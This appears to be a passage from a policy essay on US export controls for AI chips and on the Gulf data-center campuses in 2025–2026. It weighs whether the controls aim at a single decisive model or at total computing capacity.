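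The United States also loosened the controls in trade bargaining with China, which used its hold on rare earths and other materials as leverage. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the subsidiaries they controlled, but in November it suspended that change for a year. In return, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths and agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium and other materials.

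The United States made a larger concession in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is more powerful than any chip Huawei can make in quantity. Officials would instead judge each application individually. An American laboratory had to test every shipment, sales could not delay orders from American customers, and total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.

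The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would more than double China's current computing power. But under the 50% limit, American customers would first have to receive six million H200s, equal to about half of all the AI computing power in the United States. The limit probably rules out sales of three million to China, but even one million would increase China's computing power by half or more.

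### The rule of November 19, 2026

While it restricted sales, the government generally allowed Chinese companies to rent American chips in other countries. In November 2026 it restricted this too. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

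The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H200s, which would draw roughly a megawatt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting work among several buildings, because the rule adds together the processing performance of data centers that share workloads.

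Exporters now also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, and that the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

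Chip export controls heavily affect Malaysia, which attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that projects counting on Chinese AI companies as customers are now at risk.

The November rule made it harder for a Chinese company to rent 800 chips in Johor, but it also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export control on the weights of the best American models. Companies still guard their weights, and stealing them is still a crime. But an official who expected a single model to decide the contest would have had strong reason to keep that control.

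### The best model or the total

People who hold either view can support chip controls. Under the single-system view, the controls are meant to keep a rival from training a decisive model before the leader does. Under the growth view, they are meant to keep the rival's total computing power small, so that its economy gets less work out of AI for many years.

Export controls that limit a country's total computing capacity are a weak way to stop a single project unless they are extremely tight. Suppose a frontier model takes 100,000 H100 equivalents to train. China has about 1.7 million, so the training run would use 6% of them. If better enforcement cut China's total by half, the run would use 12%, and a determined government could still find the chips.

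Chip export controls do far more to limit everyday use of AI than to prevent a country from developing an excellent model. The United States has about one H100 equivalent for every 28 people, while China has about one for every 800. American data centers also serve foreign customers, so the real difference is smaller. If AI agents and robots come to do much of the work in an economy, a country with so few chips per person could have an excellent model and still be unable to run it in most of its factories.

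By this test, the recent controls fit the growth view better than the single-system view. A threshold of 760 chips is less than 1% of the training cluster in the example, so the controls cover ordinary commercial computing. The January policy limited China's purchases in proportion to American ones, which maintains a ratio between the two countries without blocking a particular capability. One of the Bureau of Industry and Security's stated aims in that policy was to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply. The controls do much less to restrict robots and machine tools, which also matter under the growth view.

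Military concerns could explain the lost sales just as well. Morrison Foerster says the long-term purpose of the controls is to deny Chinese companies the computing power to develop and use frontier AI "for military and civilian purposes". But in January the government was still willing to allow the sale of hundreds of thousands of powerful chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a firm belief in either view. Nvidia's profits and a truce over rare earths explain that decision better.

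### The campuses in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents attended the launch of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the project the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, heads a group that includes American partners. One gigawatt of the campus is planned as a single cluster, Stargate UAE, whose partners include OpenAI.

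| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 5 GW | More than 6 GW |
| Lead company | G42 | Humain, backed by the state's Public Investment Fund |
| Progress by late 2026 | Two buildings finished, for the first 200 MW | Company says construction is on schedule; seeking $2.5 billion |

Khazna, a G42 company, announced in December 2026 that it had finished the campus's first two buildings, about 19 months after the launch. That is somewhat faster than the two to three years the IEA considers normal. The buildings are now entering commissioning, the testing done before a data center opens (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Their 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned campus. At the world's average efficiency, they could run about 300,000 H100 equivalents, nearly four times as many as Horinger and more than a seventh of all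 those in China. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*).

The Saudi plan is larger and further from completion. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for at most 50 megawatts, under 1% of what the company plans.

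Both governments want an industry that can replace oil and gas, and they offer land and abundant energy to get it. In October, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Microsoft study in which the Emirates had one of the highest rates of AI use in the world and the United States ranked twenty-fourth.

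### Power within the bloc, or weights within reach of a foreign state

On the growth view, the case for building in the Gulf is that American companies have chips they struggle to connect to the grid at home, and the Gulf has power. If both plans were complete today, their data centers could run about 16 million H100 equivalents before allowing for cooling, nearly as many as Stanford HAI counted worldwide. A bloc that wants more than half of world output, as Davidson's argument requires, should build wherever its members have spare electricity.

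The United States would get only part of the bloc's gain, though. Gulf funds own much of the new capacity and can reinvest their share of the profits in more. That makes little difference as long as the Gulf states stay on the American side. If they began to sell computing power to whoever paid most, the campuses would speed up the diffusion that Davidson worries about.

The single-system view leads to the opposite advice because Aschenbrenner fears that a host government might steal the weights. A campus that only runs finished models carries some of the same risk, because a company has to put a copy of a model's weights in Abu Dhabi to run it there.

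Export licenses give the US government some control over Gulf data centers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. That many chips draw about 70 megawatts, so this approval alone would fill only a third of the two buildings that Khazna has finished. The November 2026 rule restored the general license requirement for a group of countries that includes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and it applies to Gulf data centers whether or not they have Chinese customers. The government can't take back exported chips, but it can refuse to license replacements. This gives it leverage over the owners for as long as American chips are the best and wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

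### Data centers as targets

The war with Iran showed that data centers in the Gulf are also at risk of attack. Amazon said in March 2026 that drone strikes had damaged its data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. Iran also named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. By September the Emirates were revising the plan, according to six people familiar with it who spoke to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites around the country would replace the single ten-square-mile campus, and that the planners had considered building underground.

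Iran was at war with the United States and threatened the campus as a prominent American-backed project nearby, which is not the kind of threat Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had in mind. But the Emirati response shows how an owner can weaken the deterrence they describe by spreading its chips among many protected buildings.

Data centers spread across several sites can answer customers' requests as well as one campus can, but a large training run is easier when all the chips are close together. With more sites, the model weights also have to be guarded in more buildings. The redesign therefore makes the Gulf somewhat more useful for supplying AI to an economy and somewhat less so for training one exceptional model.

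The war slowed investment less than one might have expected. In April, Epoch AI judged that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail data-center construction worldwide, though it could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that work in Abu Dhabi continued after the state-backed companies took measures to protect their workers at the height of the fighting.

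### Pax Silica and the export of American AI

The Gulf campuses are part of a wider effort to sell American AI abroad. In July 2025, on the day he released the AI Action Plan, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages of chips, data centers, models, security and applications. He wanted foreign countries to build on American technology before they could build on China's.

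The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to deal with the supply chain behind those packages. Its members promise to cooperate on minerals, energy, chipmaking and data centers, and to depend less on suppliers who might cut them off. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel were among the first to sign, and the Emirates and Qatar joined in January 2026. Jacob Helberg, who had promoted the Manhattan Project recommendation as a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, led it as an under secretary of state.

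The partnership is close to Davidson's idea of a trading bloc that could outgrow the rest of the world. Its members control different parts of the chip supply chain, and none could make advanced chips alone. Even the United States depends on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in semiconductor supply.

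A bloc in Davidson's sense would also have to keep its technology from spreading to outsiders, but the export program is designed to spread it. How far it spreads depends partly on the terms of sale. A foreign company that rents an American model over the internet can use AI without owning the chips or weights, and the seller can cut it off. A country that buys the whole package keeps the hardware, and its engineers learn how to run it. Officials who were mainly worried about diffusion would favor rentals, while officials who wanted market share would be happy with either.

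The exemptions in the November rule suggest that it aims to protect market share as well as security. In Malaysia and the four other newly restricted countries, companies headquartered in the United States can still receive advanced chips without a license if the exporter files monthly reports. Washington can supervise American cloud companies more easily than foreign ones, which is a legitimate reason for the exemption, but the exemption also gives those companies a considerable advantage over local competitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) mentions both aims, promising to promote "the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive parts of it from China.
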